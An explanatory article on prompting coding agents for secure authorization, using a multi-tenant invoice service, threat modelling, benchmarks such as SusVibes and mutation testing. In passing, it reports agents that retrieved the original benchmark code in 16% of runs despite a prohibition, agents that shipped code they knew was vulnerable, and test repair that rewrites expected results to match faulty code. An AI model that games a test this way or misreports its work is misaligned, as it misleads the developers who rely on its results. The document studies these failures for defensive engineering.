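The last sentence makes an exception to the rule's default of denying whatever the matrix doesn't allow. It avoids locking out a legitimate caller, but it could preserve an old vulnerability that a carelessly written test asserts as correct. A team with especially sensitive records might choose to deny access and report the conflict instead. Either choice is better than an instruction to prefer "the strictest reading", which leaves the agent to decide how far the rule extends. No published trial appears to have tested this kind of wording.

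### A permission rule in a banking application

In *Constitutional Spec-Driven Development*, Marri (2026) describes writing a "constitution" of 15 security principles for a banking application and using Claude to generate the code. One principle, SEC-010, reads "Every resource access MUST verify user permissions".

The first version of the account lookup did not follow the principle. It found an account by its number and returned it without checking the owner, as the faulty invoice handler does. Marri found the omission when he checked the code against the constitution. He had the model regenerate the function with an explicit reference to the principle, and the second version compared the account's owner with the caller. In this case the written principle did not prevent the fault in the first draft, but it was useful because it gave the reviewer something to check the code against.

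The corrected function has a smaller problem. Marri writes that a caller receives the same response whether an account doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, but the published code raises a "not found" error in the first case and an authorization error in the second. Unless another part of the application turns both errors into the same response, a caller can find out which account numbers are in use. SEC-010 requires the code to verify permissions but doesn't specify how it should refuse a request, so the function satisfies the principle whether or not the responses differ.

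Marri also built the application without the constitution and counted 11 security violations, compared with 3 when using it. The comparison covers one project by one developer, who may have learned from whichever version came first. The version with the constitution included a step for validating and regenerating code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written principles.

Marri also reports that the generated code complied with the principles 78% of the time when the prompt contained all 15, and 96% when it contained only the three to five relevant to the request. Although these figures come from the same project, they are a reason to repeat the invoice's expected results in the task specification even when the full rule is in the rule file.

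### Whether a named rule helps beyond what it names

A developer might object that naming a rule in the prompt improves only the behavior that rule covers. An agent that focuses on tenants could neglect everything else, leaving the invoice service protected against Birch but open to an injection attack.

The experiments partly support this objection. Dhuri's frame reduced the defects it described, and the drop in Bandit's reports doesn't prove a wider benefit, because Bandit checks for some of the same defects. But naming a fault is not always necessary. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the phrase "ready for production" prevented many failures without naming any fault, and the one-sentence reminder in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* helped three of four models. General wording seems able to prompt a recent model to use its existing knowledge of common faults, but it can't supply a policy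 that exists only in one company's plans.

The two kinds of wording therefore have different effects, and a developer can use both. It is uncertain whether combining them works better than using either alone. Blain and Noiseux's prompt combined them and achieved little, but they tested it with older models and on different kinds of fault. None of these studies found that a specific rule made an agent neglect unrelated security problems, though most were not designed to detect that.

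For authorization, a narrow rule can also miss older code. In one application in Deng and colleagues' audit, the agent applied a newly added check on callers' access keys to a new group of routes but left 11 older handlers unprotected. Incomplete changes of this kind caused 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities. The invoice rule applies when an agent adds or changes a route, so it could leave the same gap. Its third item reduces the risk by requiring tests on every route that reaches the record, but only for the type of record the agent is working on. A team that adopts the rule in an existing application also needs a separate task to test the routes already there.

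Naming a requirement doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet it, either. In the *SecProbe* vault case, the agent's task included the caller rule, but the agent enforced only the folder restriction. In another case from the same benchmark, the task required settings changes to include the current version number and a fresh nonce, a value that works only once. The agent repaired the connection and session checks but kept the faulty nonce check.

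*SecProbe* exposed such gaps with requests that satisfied every other check and varied only the condition under test. The sample rule therefore gives the Acme and Birch users the same role. The Birch user also needs a valid login and the number of an existing invoice, so that only the tenant condition can cause the refusal.

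## Asking for a threat model before code and tests

A developer can include a requirement in the prompt only after thinking of it, and someone who asks for an invoice page may not have thought about Birch at all. In *threat-model-first prompting*, the agent helps identify the requirements. Before it writes code or tests, it lists what the feature could expose, who can call it and how a caller might abuse it. The developer then corrects the proposed rules, which is easier than writing them from scratch.

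### From a "share invoice" request to one test

Suppose Acme hires Birch as its accountant, and the developer's next task reads "let users share an invoice with another company". The access matrix has so far refused Birch everything, so the feature needs new policy as well as new code. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the assets and principals. The assets are the invoice and the new share record, because anyone who can create a share can open the invoice. The principals are the invoice's owner, an Acme colleague, a Birch user, a user of a third tenant called Cedar, and an anonymous caller.
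2. State who may do what. The owner may share the invoice and withdraw the share. While the share lasts, a Birch user may read the invoice but may not change it, delete it or share it further. Cedar users and anonymous callers may do nothing. The request doesn't settle whether an Acme colleague may share the invoice.
3. List the abuses, each with a caller and a request. A Birch user shares an Acme invoice with Birch before Acme has done so. A Birch user passes a shared invoice on to Cedar. A Birch user keeps reading an invoice after Acme has withdrawn the share.
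4. Turn each abuse into a denial test with a positive control.
5. Write the code and run the tests.

The most serious of these abuses is Birch sharing Acme's invoice with itself. If the new handler checks only that the caller has logged in and that the invoice exists, Birch can give itself access to every Acme invoice, one number at a time. The tenant check on the invoice page would not help, because the page now has to admit companies that hold a share. The abuse becomes this test:

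```python
def test_birch_cannot_share_acme_invoice_with_itself(
        birch_client, acme_invoice):
    url = f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}"

    response = birch_client.post(f"{url}/shares", json={"tenant": "birch"})

    assert response.status_code == 404
    assert birch_client.get(url).status_code == 404
```

The last line checks that the refused request had no effect. In the positive control, Acme creates the same share and Birch can open the invoice:

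```python
def test_acme_can_share_invoice_with_birch(
        acme_client, birch_client, acme_invoice):
    url = f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}"

    response = acme_client.post(f"{url}/shares", json={"tenant": "birch"})

    assert response.status_code == 201
    assert birch_client.get(url).status_code == 200
```

If the agent runs both tests before it writes the share handler, the denial test passes because the address doesn't exist yet. This early pass is normal and gives no information about the handler, though many teams expect a new test to fail until the feature exists.

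### How a wrong policy gets past the tests

The main reason to ask for a threat model first is that it puts the unstated rule in writing. When an agent writes a handler directly from the request, its assumption about who may share an invoice appears only in a query condition or nowhere in the code, and a reviewer has to notice the gap. In a threat model, the agent writes the assumption as a sentence, such as "anyone who can read an invoice may share it", which a product manager can reject without reading any code.

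But if nobody rejects the rule, the procedure can make the mistake harder to find. The rule would let Birch pass Acme's invoices to Cedar. The agent would write a handler that lets every reader share and a test asserting that Birch can share with Cedar, and the test would pass. Tests normally expose a mistake when the code's behavior differs from what they assert. This handler and test match because both come from the same wrong sentence, and more tests derived from that sentence wouldn't expose the mistake either.

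Having different agents write the code and the tests solves only part of this problem. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a workflow that freezes the test suite before any code exists and has the coding agent write its first version without seeing the tests. This prevents mistakes in the code from carrying over into the tests, and the agent can't tailor its first version to the tests. But if the code and the tests are both based on the rule "anyone who can read an invoice may share it", both will contain the same mistake.

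A person therefore needs to check the policy before the agent turns it into tests. The prompt can make this quicker by having the agent mark its guesses:

```markdown
Before you write code or tests for this feature, write a threat model of
at most one page.

- List the records the feature exposes and the kinds of caller.
- For each caller and operation, write "allowed" or "denied" and give the
  source: the task, docs/access-matrix.md, or "guess".
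- List the abuses. For each one, give the caller, the exact request, and
  what must still be true afterwards.
- Name a denial test and a positive control for each abuse.

Then stop. Continue when I have answered every "guess".
```

An agent that runs unattended can't wait for an answer, so it should fall back on the sample rule's default and deny the operation.

### Naming likely weaknesses before coding

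None of the studies below tested all five steps, but one tested a simpler version in which the agent names likely weaknesses before it starts. SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, first appeared in December 2025. The revised version, published at a machine-learning conference in 2026, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects.

The researchers started from commits in which programmers had fixed a known vulnerability. For each commit, they took the version just before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and had an agent write a request for that feature without mentioning security. The agent under test then had to rebuild the feature in the full repository, which averaged 236,000 lines. The researchers ran one set of tests for the feature's behavior and another for the original vulnerability. Five software engineering experts reviewed the security tests, since a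 test written for one fix may reject other secure solutions.

The researchers combined three agent frameworks with four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-agent, an open-source framework, produced the most working solutions with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked in 57.0% of tasks but was both working and secure in only 11.8%. Although the prompt contained a general security reminder, about four-fifths of the working solutions were vulnerable.

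The team tried two additions to that prompt, using only SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. The first, called self-selection, gave the agent a list of weakness types from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. The agent had to save the most relevant types in a file before changing any code, and then guard against them. The second told the agent which type the task was testing. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

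| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) | 21% |
| Agent names likely weaknesses first | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) | 29% |
| Prompt names the tested weakness | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) | 27% |

Self-selection produced five more solutions that were both working and secure, but 13 fewer working solutions overall. A gain of five in 186 could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the agent defended its code better but sometimes focused so much on security that it neglected functional requirements or edge cases.

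The agent's lists were long and often incomplete. It chose an average of 7.2 types of weakness per task, although a typical task had only one. The lists contained 67% of the correct types for secure solutions and 56% for solutions that worked but were vulnerable. So in many of the vulnerable solutions, the agent had named the relevant type and still failed to prevent the weakness.

Self-selection also leaves out most of a threat model. For the share feature, an agent might correctly choose "authorization bypass through user-controlled key" from the catalogue, but that label doesn't specify whether Birch may share Acme's invoice with Cedar. The prompt also required neither a policy nor any tests. The result is a reason to watch for broken features when asking for security analysis first, but it provides little evidence about whether a written policy with matching tests would work better.

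### Newer models on SusVibes

Danqing Wang, who co-wrote the SusVibes paper, has since led two more studies that use the benchmark, so the three are not fully independent. One of them, *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT 5.6 Sol's code worked in 84.4% of tasks and was both working and secure in 21.5%. For Muse Spark 1.3, the figures were 79.6% and 15.6%. About 25% of GPT 5.6 Sol's working solutions and about 20% of Muse Spark 1.3's were therefore secure, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The newer models are much better at building the feature, but their working code is only slightly more likely to be secure, if at all. The comparison is approximate because *AuraForge* used a simpler agent framework.

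Neither follow-up study repeated self-selection with the newer models. A model that builds features more reliably might lose less functionality when it has to name weaknesses first, but this remains untested.

Agents can also score well on SusVibes by finding the original code. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 runs in which the agent had access to the repository's history and the internet. The agent retrieved the original implementation in 16% of them, even though the prompt prohibited this. For their own evaluation, the team blocked commands that could download that code.

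### Security planning in agents' work

In the other follow-up study, *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how agents arrived at secure and vulnerable solutions. They ran GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.5 35B, an open model that proved less secure, on SusVibes and compared them on the tasks for which both produced working code. They used a language model to assess whether the agent in each run had planned for a security risk, written a protection or tested one, and whether this work addressed the particular vulnerability in the task. Qwen was less than half as likely as GPT 5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively for the hidden vulnerability.

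This comparison can't show that planning made the code secure. The two models differ in many ways, and a more capable model may both plan more and write better code without one causing the other. Wang, Peng and colleagues therefore also compared secure and vulnerable solutions within GPT 5.6 Sol's 166 working runs. Security correlated with planning for the right vulnerability (0.285), writing a protection against it (0.469), and testing for it (0.199), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

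Even within one model, the tasks differ. An obvious risk is easier both to plan for and to prevent, so secure solutions would include more planning even if planning had no effect on security. The researchers acknowledge that task difficulty could explain their results. The labels are also uncertain because GPT 5.6 Sol assigned them, including those for its own runs.

Security work that missed the relevant risk showed no such benefit. When the team counted all security tests, including those that didn't address the task's vulnerability, testing had a slightly negative correlation with security (−0.194).

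### What happened when models practiced planning and testing

Training experiments provide stronger evidence than these correlations because the researchers control what changes. Wang, Peng and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 3.5 35B on two collections of successful agent runs. One contained 1,670 examples of writing code. The other contained 1,648 examples, including 95 of identifying likely weaknesses from a feature request and 110 of writing a test that distinguishes vulnerable code from secure code. They then tested the models on 420 web back ends, with three runs each.

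| Training | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 18.5% | 55% |
| Coding examples only | 43.4% | 24.1% | 55% |
| Coding, planning and testing examples | 47.7% | 32.2% | 68% |

Training on coding examples alone helped the model write more working back ends, but the share of those that were secure stayed the same. Adding planning and testing examples raised that share too. The benefit did not appear on 100 tasks that added features to existing repositories. On those, 13.3% of solutions were working and secure without training, 10.0% after training on coding examples alone, and 12.7% after training on the mix. The invoice service is closer to this second kind of task.

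Further training also helped on repositories. In one method, the model received detailed hints about each vulnerability and then learned to produce similar output without them. On 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data, working solutions rose from 16 to 30, and solutions that were both working and secure rose from 6 to 15. Part of the security gain therefore came from more solutions working. Unlike self-selection in the prompt, this training did not reduce the number of working solutions.

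These effects come from changing the model's weights, and a prompt that asks for a plan may not have the same effect. The most useful result for prompting comes from the hints, which the team wrote at four levels of detail, from the type of weakness to concrete inputs and the expected secure behavior. Naming the type barely improved security, but the most detailed hints helped more. The researchers conclude that the difficult part is turning a known category into a concrete threat to the code being written. That supports asking the agent for a specific threat, such as "a Birch user posts to Acme's share address", instead of a category like "broken access control". However, the most detailed hints came from a model that had seen the security tests, and an agent planning the share feature would have to work out such details itself.

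### One agent states the property, another writes the tests

*AuraForge*, a system that generates security tests for known vulnerabilities, separates the threat model from test writing. Its first agent reads public descriptions of a vulnerability and has no access to the repository. It describes the attacker, what they could gain, and the invariant, an effect that must always hold. It also lists the places an attacker can reach, the different ways to attack them, and details that may vary between correct implementations.

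The second agent works inside the repository. It receives this description, the feature request and the vulnerable code, and writes tests for every listed attack. It can temporarily apply the historical fix to confirm that its tests fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the corrected one. The system then repeats this check in fresh environments and accepts a suite only if at least one test distinguishes the two versions.

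The first agent deliberately leaves defenses out of its description. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain that public sources mention only a few of the possible defenses, and that naming one would steer the tests toward it. For the share feature, the description "the handler compares the invoice's tenant with the caller's" could lead to a test that looks for this comparison and rejects a handler that prevents the abuse with a database query. "Birch cannot open an Acme invoice that Acme has not shared" leaves the programmer free to choose a defense. A project may still require a 404 where its policy calls for one.

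The team compared the generated tests with the project maintainers' tests on 2,450 working solutions from two agents. Both sets caught over 98% of the vulnerable solutions. The maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure ones, mostly because they required a detail of the original fix, while the generated tests wrongly rejected 2.8%. In tasks on authentication and authorization, the maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 10 of 75 secure solutions and missed 5 of 420 vulnerable ones. The generated tests wrongly rejected 4 and missed 3. Where both sets gave the same result for a solution, the team assumed that result was correct, so these figures exclude mistakes common to both.

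A vulnerability in Sentry, an error-tracking service, shows why a threat model should list the principals. Sentry lets a company's employees connect their company login to an existing Sentry account. The vulnerability let an attacker whose company login carried a victim's email address confirm the connection and take over the victim's account. The maintainers' test ran this attack only as an anonymous caller. Four agent-written solutions passed it because they checked that the caller was logged in, but they never checked that the caller owned the account. The generated suite also ran the attack as another logged-in user, and all four solutions failed. As a positive control, the suite had the owner connect their own login.

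*AuraForge* starts from a published vulnerability, so the first agent can read which property the software violated. The share feature has no advisory to read because it hasn't been built yet. The results show that an agent can write good tests from a sound description of the threat, but not that it can produce such a description from a feature request alone.

### Separating the threat model from longer thinking

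An agent that writes a threat model spends more time reasoning before it writes code, and any improvement might come from that extra reasoning. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) recommends step-by-step reasoning, without a threat model, as a way to avoid missing security checks. If that alone protected the share feature, the agent would not need to list assets and abuses.

A *reason-first control* would address this by having one group of agents write a threat model and another write an equally long plan about something else, such as how to structure the code. Dhuri similarly compared his rule file with a neutral file of the same length. None of the experiments in this section included such a control. SusVibes compared self-selection with a prompt that did not ask for written analysis, and SecureVibe varied the training examples but did not control how long the model reasoned.

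The evidence suggests that the content of the reasoning matters. Detailed hints helped more than the name of a weakness, and security tests aimed at the wrong risk did not indicate that the code was secure. However, among SusVibes tasks that the agent solved under every prompt, the code was slightly more secure when the agent chose the weaknesses itself than when it was told which weakness was tested. The researchers suspect that choosing the weaknesses led the agent to understand the risk in context, which would be a benefit of the reasoning itself.

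More reasoning about security does not always lead to safer code. Deng and colleagues saw agents acknowledge a risk and deliver the vulnerable version anyway. *Decalage* (2026) tested four small code models with a general prompt and a security prompt. The security prompt more than doubled the share of reasoning about input validation, resource handling and threats, but the code reflected only part of the change. The usable programs showed no clear difference in security between the two prompts, although the samples were small. Most coding agents use stronger models than these, so the gap between reasoning and code may be narrower for them.

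For this reason, a trial of threat-model-first prompting should also vary whether the agent must write tests for the abuses it identifies. Using the share feature, the experimenters could compare immediate coding, a neutral plan, a threat model alone, and a threat model with denial tests. They would run their own hidden tests as Acme, Birch and Cedar. They would also need to compare each agent's written policy with the intended one, because an agent that correctly implements the wrong policy needs a different remedy from one that forgets a planned check.

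## Whether the tests would catch a missing check

Suppose the agent follows the rule and adds a dozen tests to the invoice service, with names like `test_birch_cannot_update_acme_invoice`, and they all pass. That doesn't show that they would fail if a check were missing. A reviewer can find out directly by removing a check and running the tests again.

### Removing one check at a time

Mutation testing systematically checks whether a test suite catches faults. A person or a tool creates mutants, which are copies of the program with one small deliberate fault each, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant.

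In an *authorization mutant*, the deliberate fault removes or weakens one authorization check. For the corrected invoice handler, one such mutant leaves out the tenant condition:

```python
# Original
invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(
    id=invoice_id, tenant_id=current_user.tenant_id).first_or_404()

# Mutant
invoice = Invoice.query.filter_by(id=invoice_id).first_or_404()
```

A suite's authorization mutation score is then:

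score = authorization mutants detected ÷ non-equivalent authorization mutants

An equivalent mutant responds to every request as the original does, so no test can detect it. If a shared layer already restricts every query to the caller's tenant, deleting the handler's own tenant condition changes nothing, and the team leaves that mutant out of the score. No tool can recognize every equivalent mutant, so a person has to review the mutants the tests missed. When two checks duplicate each other, removing either one alone is harmless but removing both exposes Acme's invoices, so the team should also make a mutant that lacks both.

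The following example is an illustration, not an experimental result. The invoice service has three handlers, which read, list and update invoices. Each has the tenant condition in its query and no `if`. A one-principal suite has three tests, in which an Acme user reads, lists and updates Acme's invoices. A two-tenant suite adds three tests, in which a Birch user tries to read Acme's invoice, tries to update it, and lists Birch's invoices so the test can check that Acme's is absent. Both suites run every line of the handlers, so both have 100% line coverage.

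| Authorization mutant | One-principal suite | Two-tenant suite |
|---|---|---|
| Read: no tenant condition | Missed | Detected |
| List: no tenant condition | Missed | Detected |
| Update: no tenant condition | Missed | Detected |
| Read: uses a tenant identifier from the web address if there is one | Missed | Missed |
| Score | 0 of 4 (0%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The last mutant weakens the check instead of removing it. Birch's ordinary request still returns 404, but Birch can read Acme's invoice by adding Acme's tenant identifier to the address. A test that makes this request would raise the score to 4 of 4.

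A standard mutation tool might not produce any of these mutants. PITest, a widely used tool for Java, makes changes such as negating a condition, shifting the boundary of a comparison or replacing a return value. None of these changes deletes a condition from a database query.

A standard mutation tool can also overrate a one-principal suite. Suppose the handler uses an `if` to refuse requests when the tenants differ. Negating the condition makes the handler refuse Acme and admit Birch. The Acme test then fails, so the tool counts the mutant as detected, even though no test sends a forbidden request. Deleting the `if` admits both companies, and the Acme test still passes. A high general mutation score is therefore weak evidence that the suite would catch a missing authorization check.

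For a similar reason, the team should look at which tests fail. A careless edit that crashes the handler makes every test fail, including the positive controls. The result is informative only if the denial test fails while the rightful user's request still succeeds.

A list of mutants based on the existing checks would omit a handler that never had a tenant condition, because there is no condition to remove. The team can avoid this by starting from the access matrix. For every denied cell on every route, someone finds the check that enforces the denial and makes a copy of the code without it. If there is no such check, they have found a vulnerability without running a test.

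### How a denial test can pass for the wrong reason

A denial test passes whenever the application refuses the request, for whatever reason. In the examples below, the tests pass even though the application has an authorization fault.

| Problem | Example | Why the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| The record does not exist | Birch requests invoice 9999, which the setup never stored | Every version of the handler returns 404 |
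| The caller is not logged in | The setup mistypes Birch's password, and the test asserts only that the status is not 200 | The login check refuses the request |
| Both users share a tenant | An Acme clerk tries to delete an invoice, which only managers may do | The role check refuses the clerk, but a Birch manager could delete the invoice |
| The test mocks the authorization layer | The test replaces the permission function with one that always refuses | The real permission function never runs |
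| No test tries the list endpoint | Birch requests invoice 1042 but never requests `/invoices` | The read handler is correct, but the list includes Acme's invoices |
| The write happens before the refusal | The handler saves Birch's new amount, then compares the tenants and returns 404 | The test checks only the status |

These examples come from reasoning about the invoice service and give no indication of how often agents make each mistake.

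Authorization mutants can expose most of these problems without anyone having to anticipate them. A test that requests invoice 9999 gets a 404 with or without the tenant condition, so it doesn't detect the mutant that removes the condition, and the reviewer knows that the test is useless. The same happens if Birch isn't logged in or if both users work for Acme. A mutant of the list handler goes undetected if no test calls that handler. Exposing premature writes requires a different kind of mutant, which moves the check below the line that saves the new amount.

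The usual positive control rules out only some of these mistakes. If Acme can read invoice 1042, the invoice exists, but this doesn't show that the Birch user has logged in. A second control can have Birch read an invoice of its own:

```python
def test_birch_cannot_read_acme_invoice(
        acme_client, birch_client, acme_invoice, birch_invoice):
    acme_url = f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}"
    birch_url = f"/invoices/{birch_invoice.id}"

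    assert acme_client.get(acme_url).status_code == 200
    assert birch_client.get(birch_url).status_code == 200
    assert birch_client.get(acme_url).status_code == 404
```

A shared tenant can also make a test fail on correct code. If the setup accidentally puts the Birch user in Acme, the corrected handler returns Acme's invoice, and the last assertion fails. The sample rule requires the agent to correct the application when a test fails, so the agent might add an owner check that locks out Acme's own employees. The test setup should therefore assert that the two users belong to different tenants.

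### Tests that mock the authorization layer

A mock is a stand-in that a test uses in place of part of the program or an outside service. For example, a test of the invoice service might replace the email service so that nobody receives a real message. In the following test, the mock replaces the part that matters:

```python
def test_birch_cannot_read_acme_invoice(birch_client, acme_invoice):
    with patch("app.invoices.can_read", return_value=False):
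        response = birch_client.get(f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}")
    assert response.status_code == 404
```

Here the handler calls `can_read` to decide whether to return the invoice. The test replaces that function with one that always denies access, then checks that the handler does not return the invoice. It would fail if the handler never called `can_read`, so it has some value. But it would still pass if the real function approved every caller.

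*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that 36% of the 11,035 coding-agent commits that changed tests added a mock, compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests. The study examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, and identified agents' work from the author and co-author names on each commit.

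The difference is smaller within individual projects. In repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for other contributors, which the researchers classify as a small effect. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from the kinds of projects in which people use agents.

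Hora and Robbes did not examine authorization or measure the quality of the tests. They counted a commit if it introduced a name containing a term such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", so a harmless replacement for the email service counted the same as a replacement for `can_read`. The 36% is therefore not the share of agents' authorization tests that mock the check. It is still a reason for a reviewer to look for this mistake, because mocks are common in agents' tests and an authorization test that mocks the check can look complete.

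A rule file can address mocking directly. Hora and Robbes searched GitHub in October 2025 and found the word "test" in about 102,000 of 112,000 CLAUDE.md files, but "mock" in only 13,000. For the invoice service, a suitable addition might be:

```markdown
In authorization tests, do not mock the permission functions, the
caller's tenant or the database. You may mock services outside the
application, such as email.
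```

This wording still allows a test helper that logs a user in without a password, as long as it loads the stored user with the correct tenant. The tenant check then runs as it would in the live application.

### When the expected result comes from faulty code

A test needs an expected result, and something has to supply it. Testers call that source the *test oracle*. For the Birch test, the oracle is the policy that an invoice is private to the tenant that issued it. An agent that doesn't know the policy may use the code as its oracle. Given the faulty handler, it might write this:

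```python
def test_logged_in_user_can_read_invoice(birch_client, acme_invoice):
    response = birch_client.get(f"/invoices/{acme_invoice.id}")
    assert response.status_code == 200
```

This two-tenant test uses real users and a real record, and it passes. But it asserts that Birch may read Acme's invoice, so if a programmer later adds the missing condition, the test will fail and the fix will look like a mistake.

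Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) describe a real case from a Java text library in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*. A method should have treated two pieces of text with the same contents as equal, even if the program stored them in different types of object, but the faulty version returned "false" for such a pair. A model wrote a test that expected "true" when it was given the correct version, and one that expected "false" when it was given the faulty version with the same prompt.

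They also cite earlier research in which models could write tests that exposed a fault even when given the faulty code, but did so less often than when given correct code. Another study they cite found that documentation helped models infer what the code was meant to do. The access matrix gives the agent such documentation, although neither finding concerned access rules.

Automated repair of failing tests can introduce the same mistake. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MutGen, a test generator that uses a model to fix failing tests. If the program returns a different value from the one a test expects, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the returned one. If a true-or-false assertion fails, the model reverses it.

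This is reasonable for MutGen's experiments, which used programs with known correct solutions. The procedure would be harmful in the invoice service, where the Birch test expects 404, the faulty handler returns 200, and the repair would change the expected status to 200. The sample rule forbids such changes for this reason.

### A user-profile test that guesses the policy

An agent can also take the policy from general ideas about access control. *BlueCodeAgent* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for vulnerabilities in code using security principles that it derives from similar examples. If the system reports a vulnerability, a model writes and runs tests, and the system uses the results to decide whether the vulnerability is real.

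One of their examples is a function that returns a user's profile. Its documentation says that it returns the profile if the caller is "authorized to view" it, but doesn't say who is authorized. The code lets users read their own profiles and administrators read everyone's. The initial analysis reported a missing authorization check. The system then generated tests asserting that an administrator can read another user's profile, that users can read their own, and that an ordinary user can't read someone else's. All the tests passed, and the system concluded that there was no vulnerability.

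The benchmark also labels this function safe, so the conclusion was correct. But the tests checked for the same rule that the code already enforced, and nobody had supplied that rule as the product's policy. The general principles contained a similar rule, so it isn't possible to tell whether the model took the rule from the principles or the code.

The generated test for administrators reports a problem if an administrator *cannot* read another user's profile. This doesn't matter in the example, which has no tenants, but it could do harm in an application with several. If the administrator worked for Birch and the other user for Acme, the test would treat a correct refusal as a fault. An agent that copied the pattern into the invoice service would be testing the wrong policy.

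Another of the generated tests gets a refusal for the wrong reason. It creates a user without a role, has that user request the administrator's profile, and expects the response "Profile not found". The profile exists, but looking up the missing role causes an error, which the code handles the same way as a missing profile. The test therefore passes without showing that the function made a decision about access.

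Guo and colleagues measured the effect of such tests on 280 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the security principles, the system wrongly flagged 62 safe pieces and missed 17 vulnerable ones. Adding the generated tests reduced the false alarms to 50 but increased the missed vulnerabilities to 21.

The benchmark includes missing and incorrect authorization, but the results are not broken down by vulnerability type, so the small increase in misses can't be attributed to guessed policies. Still, a passing test is a poor reason to dismiss a suspected authorization fault unless the test's expected result comes from an approved policy.

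### Using missed mutants to prompt better tests

An agent can use a mutant that the suite misses to decide which test to write next. For the invoice service, the feedback might be "We removed the tenant condition from the update handler, and every test still passed." This is much more specific than "write better authorization tests".

MutGen uses this method for ordinary faults. It runs PITest, puts details of the mutants in the prompt, and asks the model for tests that would detect the ones not yet caught. After running and repairing the new tests, it can repeat the process. In one example, the program checks whether a date is valid, and a mutant rejects the first day of certain months. Only a test of day 1 distinguishes the mutant from the original, since both reject day 0.

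Wang, Xu and colleagues evaluated MutGen with Llama 3.3 on 204 small Java programs, each with one method to test. They compared it against the same model without feedback about mutants, and against EvoSuite, an older tool that generates tests by automated search.

| Method | Line coverage, first set | Mutation score, first set | Line coverage, second set | Mutation score, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
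| EvoSuite | 95.6% | 69.5% | 99.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.3 without mutant feedback | 96.2% | 77.9% | 96.3% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 98.3% | 89.5% | 98.4% | 89.1% |

Coverage differs little, but MutGen's mutation scores are considerably higher. In an extreme case, a model-written suite for one program had 100% coverage but a mutation score of 4%. Similarly, the one-principal suite in the invoice example runs every line but detects no authorization mutants.

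These results are weaker evidence for MutGen than they appear, because PITest supplied both the feedback and the final score. Tests written with PITest's feedback should score higher on PITest. Wang, Xu and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that tests with a higher mutation score also find more real faults.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate system that provides some evidence for that assumption. One agent writes tests, another writes mutants that those tests fail to detect, and each tries again after receiving the other's results. On real faults from Java projects, the system raised the fault detection rate by 8.56% over the best earlier method based on language models. It also detected 11 of 12 faults in a small Python trial.

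An agent could write authorization mutants in the same way. Chang and colleagues limit each mutant to one changed line, which is enough to delete a tenant condition but usually not to move a check after a write. Their system also treats the program it receives as correct. Given the faulty invoice handler, the mutant agent would have no tenant condition to remove, and the test agent would have no reason to add a Birch test.

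Meta's ACH system deals with a subject closer to authorization. Wang, Xu and colleagues describe it as work on privacy-critical Kotlin applications such as WhatsApp and Instagram, in which a language model writes the mutants and the system generates new tests from existing ones. They note that ACH then has the problem of recognizing equivalent mutants. They describe the system only briefly and don't report how many useful tests it produced, or whether any of them involved one user trying to reach another's data.

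None of these accounts reports a separate result for authorization mutants. The method seems well suited to them, because a deleted tenant condition is easy to describe and implies a specific test. An agent could still write a denial test that passes for the wrong reason, so someone has to run the new test on the mutant and confirm it fails.

### Whether coverage and mutation scores predict real bug detection

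Zhao and colleagues tested how well the usual measures of a test suite predict whether it finds real bugs. They took faulty and corrected versions of 318 methods from 17 Java projects, and had eleven language models write tests for both versions. Two of the models ran with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. Together, these produced over 100,000 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

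When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those with higher average mutation scores and branch coverage tended to find more bugs. Across the 13 configurations, each measure had a correlation of 0.86 with bug detection, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Models that wrote more tests did not find clearly more bugs, so a large number of new authorization tests is not evidence that the tests are good.

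The strong result for coverage is compatible with the invoice example because the two concern different comparisons. A better model may both cover more code and write more careful assertions, which would make coverage correlate with bug detection across many kinds of bug. In the invoice example, both suites have the same coverage by design, so coverage can't distinguish them.

Within a single model, the correlations were weak. If a team keeps the same agent and adds a new rule, a small increase in coverage or in the general mutation score would therefore be weak evidence that the rule improved the tests. Zhao and colleagues did not study exactly this case, however. They compared random selections of one model's test suites and did not vary the instructions.

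They also compared two ways of calculating a mutation score. The raw score is the share of all the method's mutants that the tests detected, while the normalized score counts only the mutants in code that the tests ran. Across models, the raw score was the better guide. The normalized score's correlation was 0.49, which could be due to chance.

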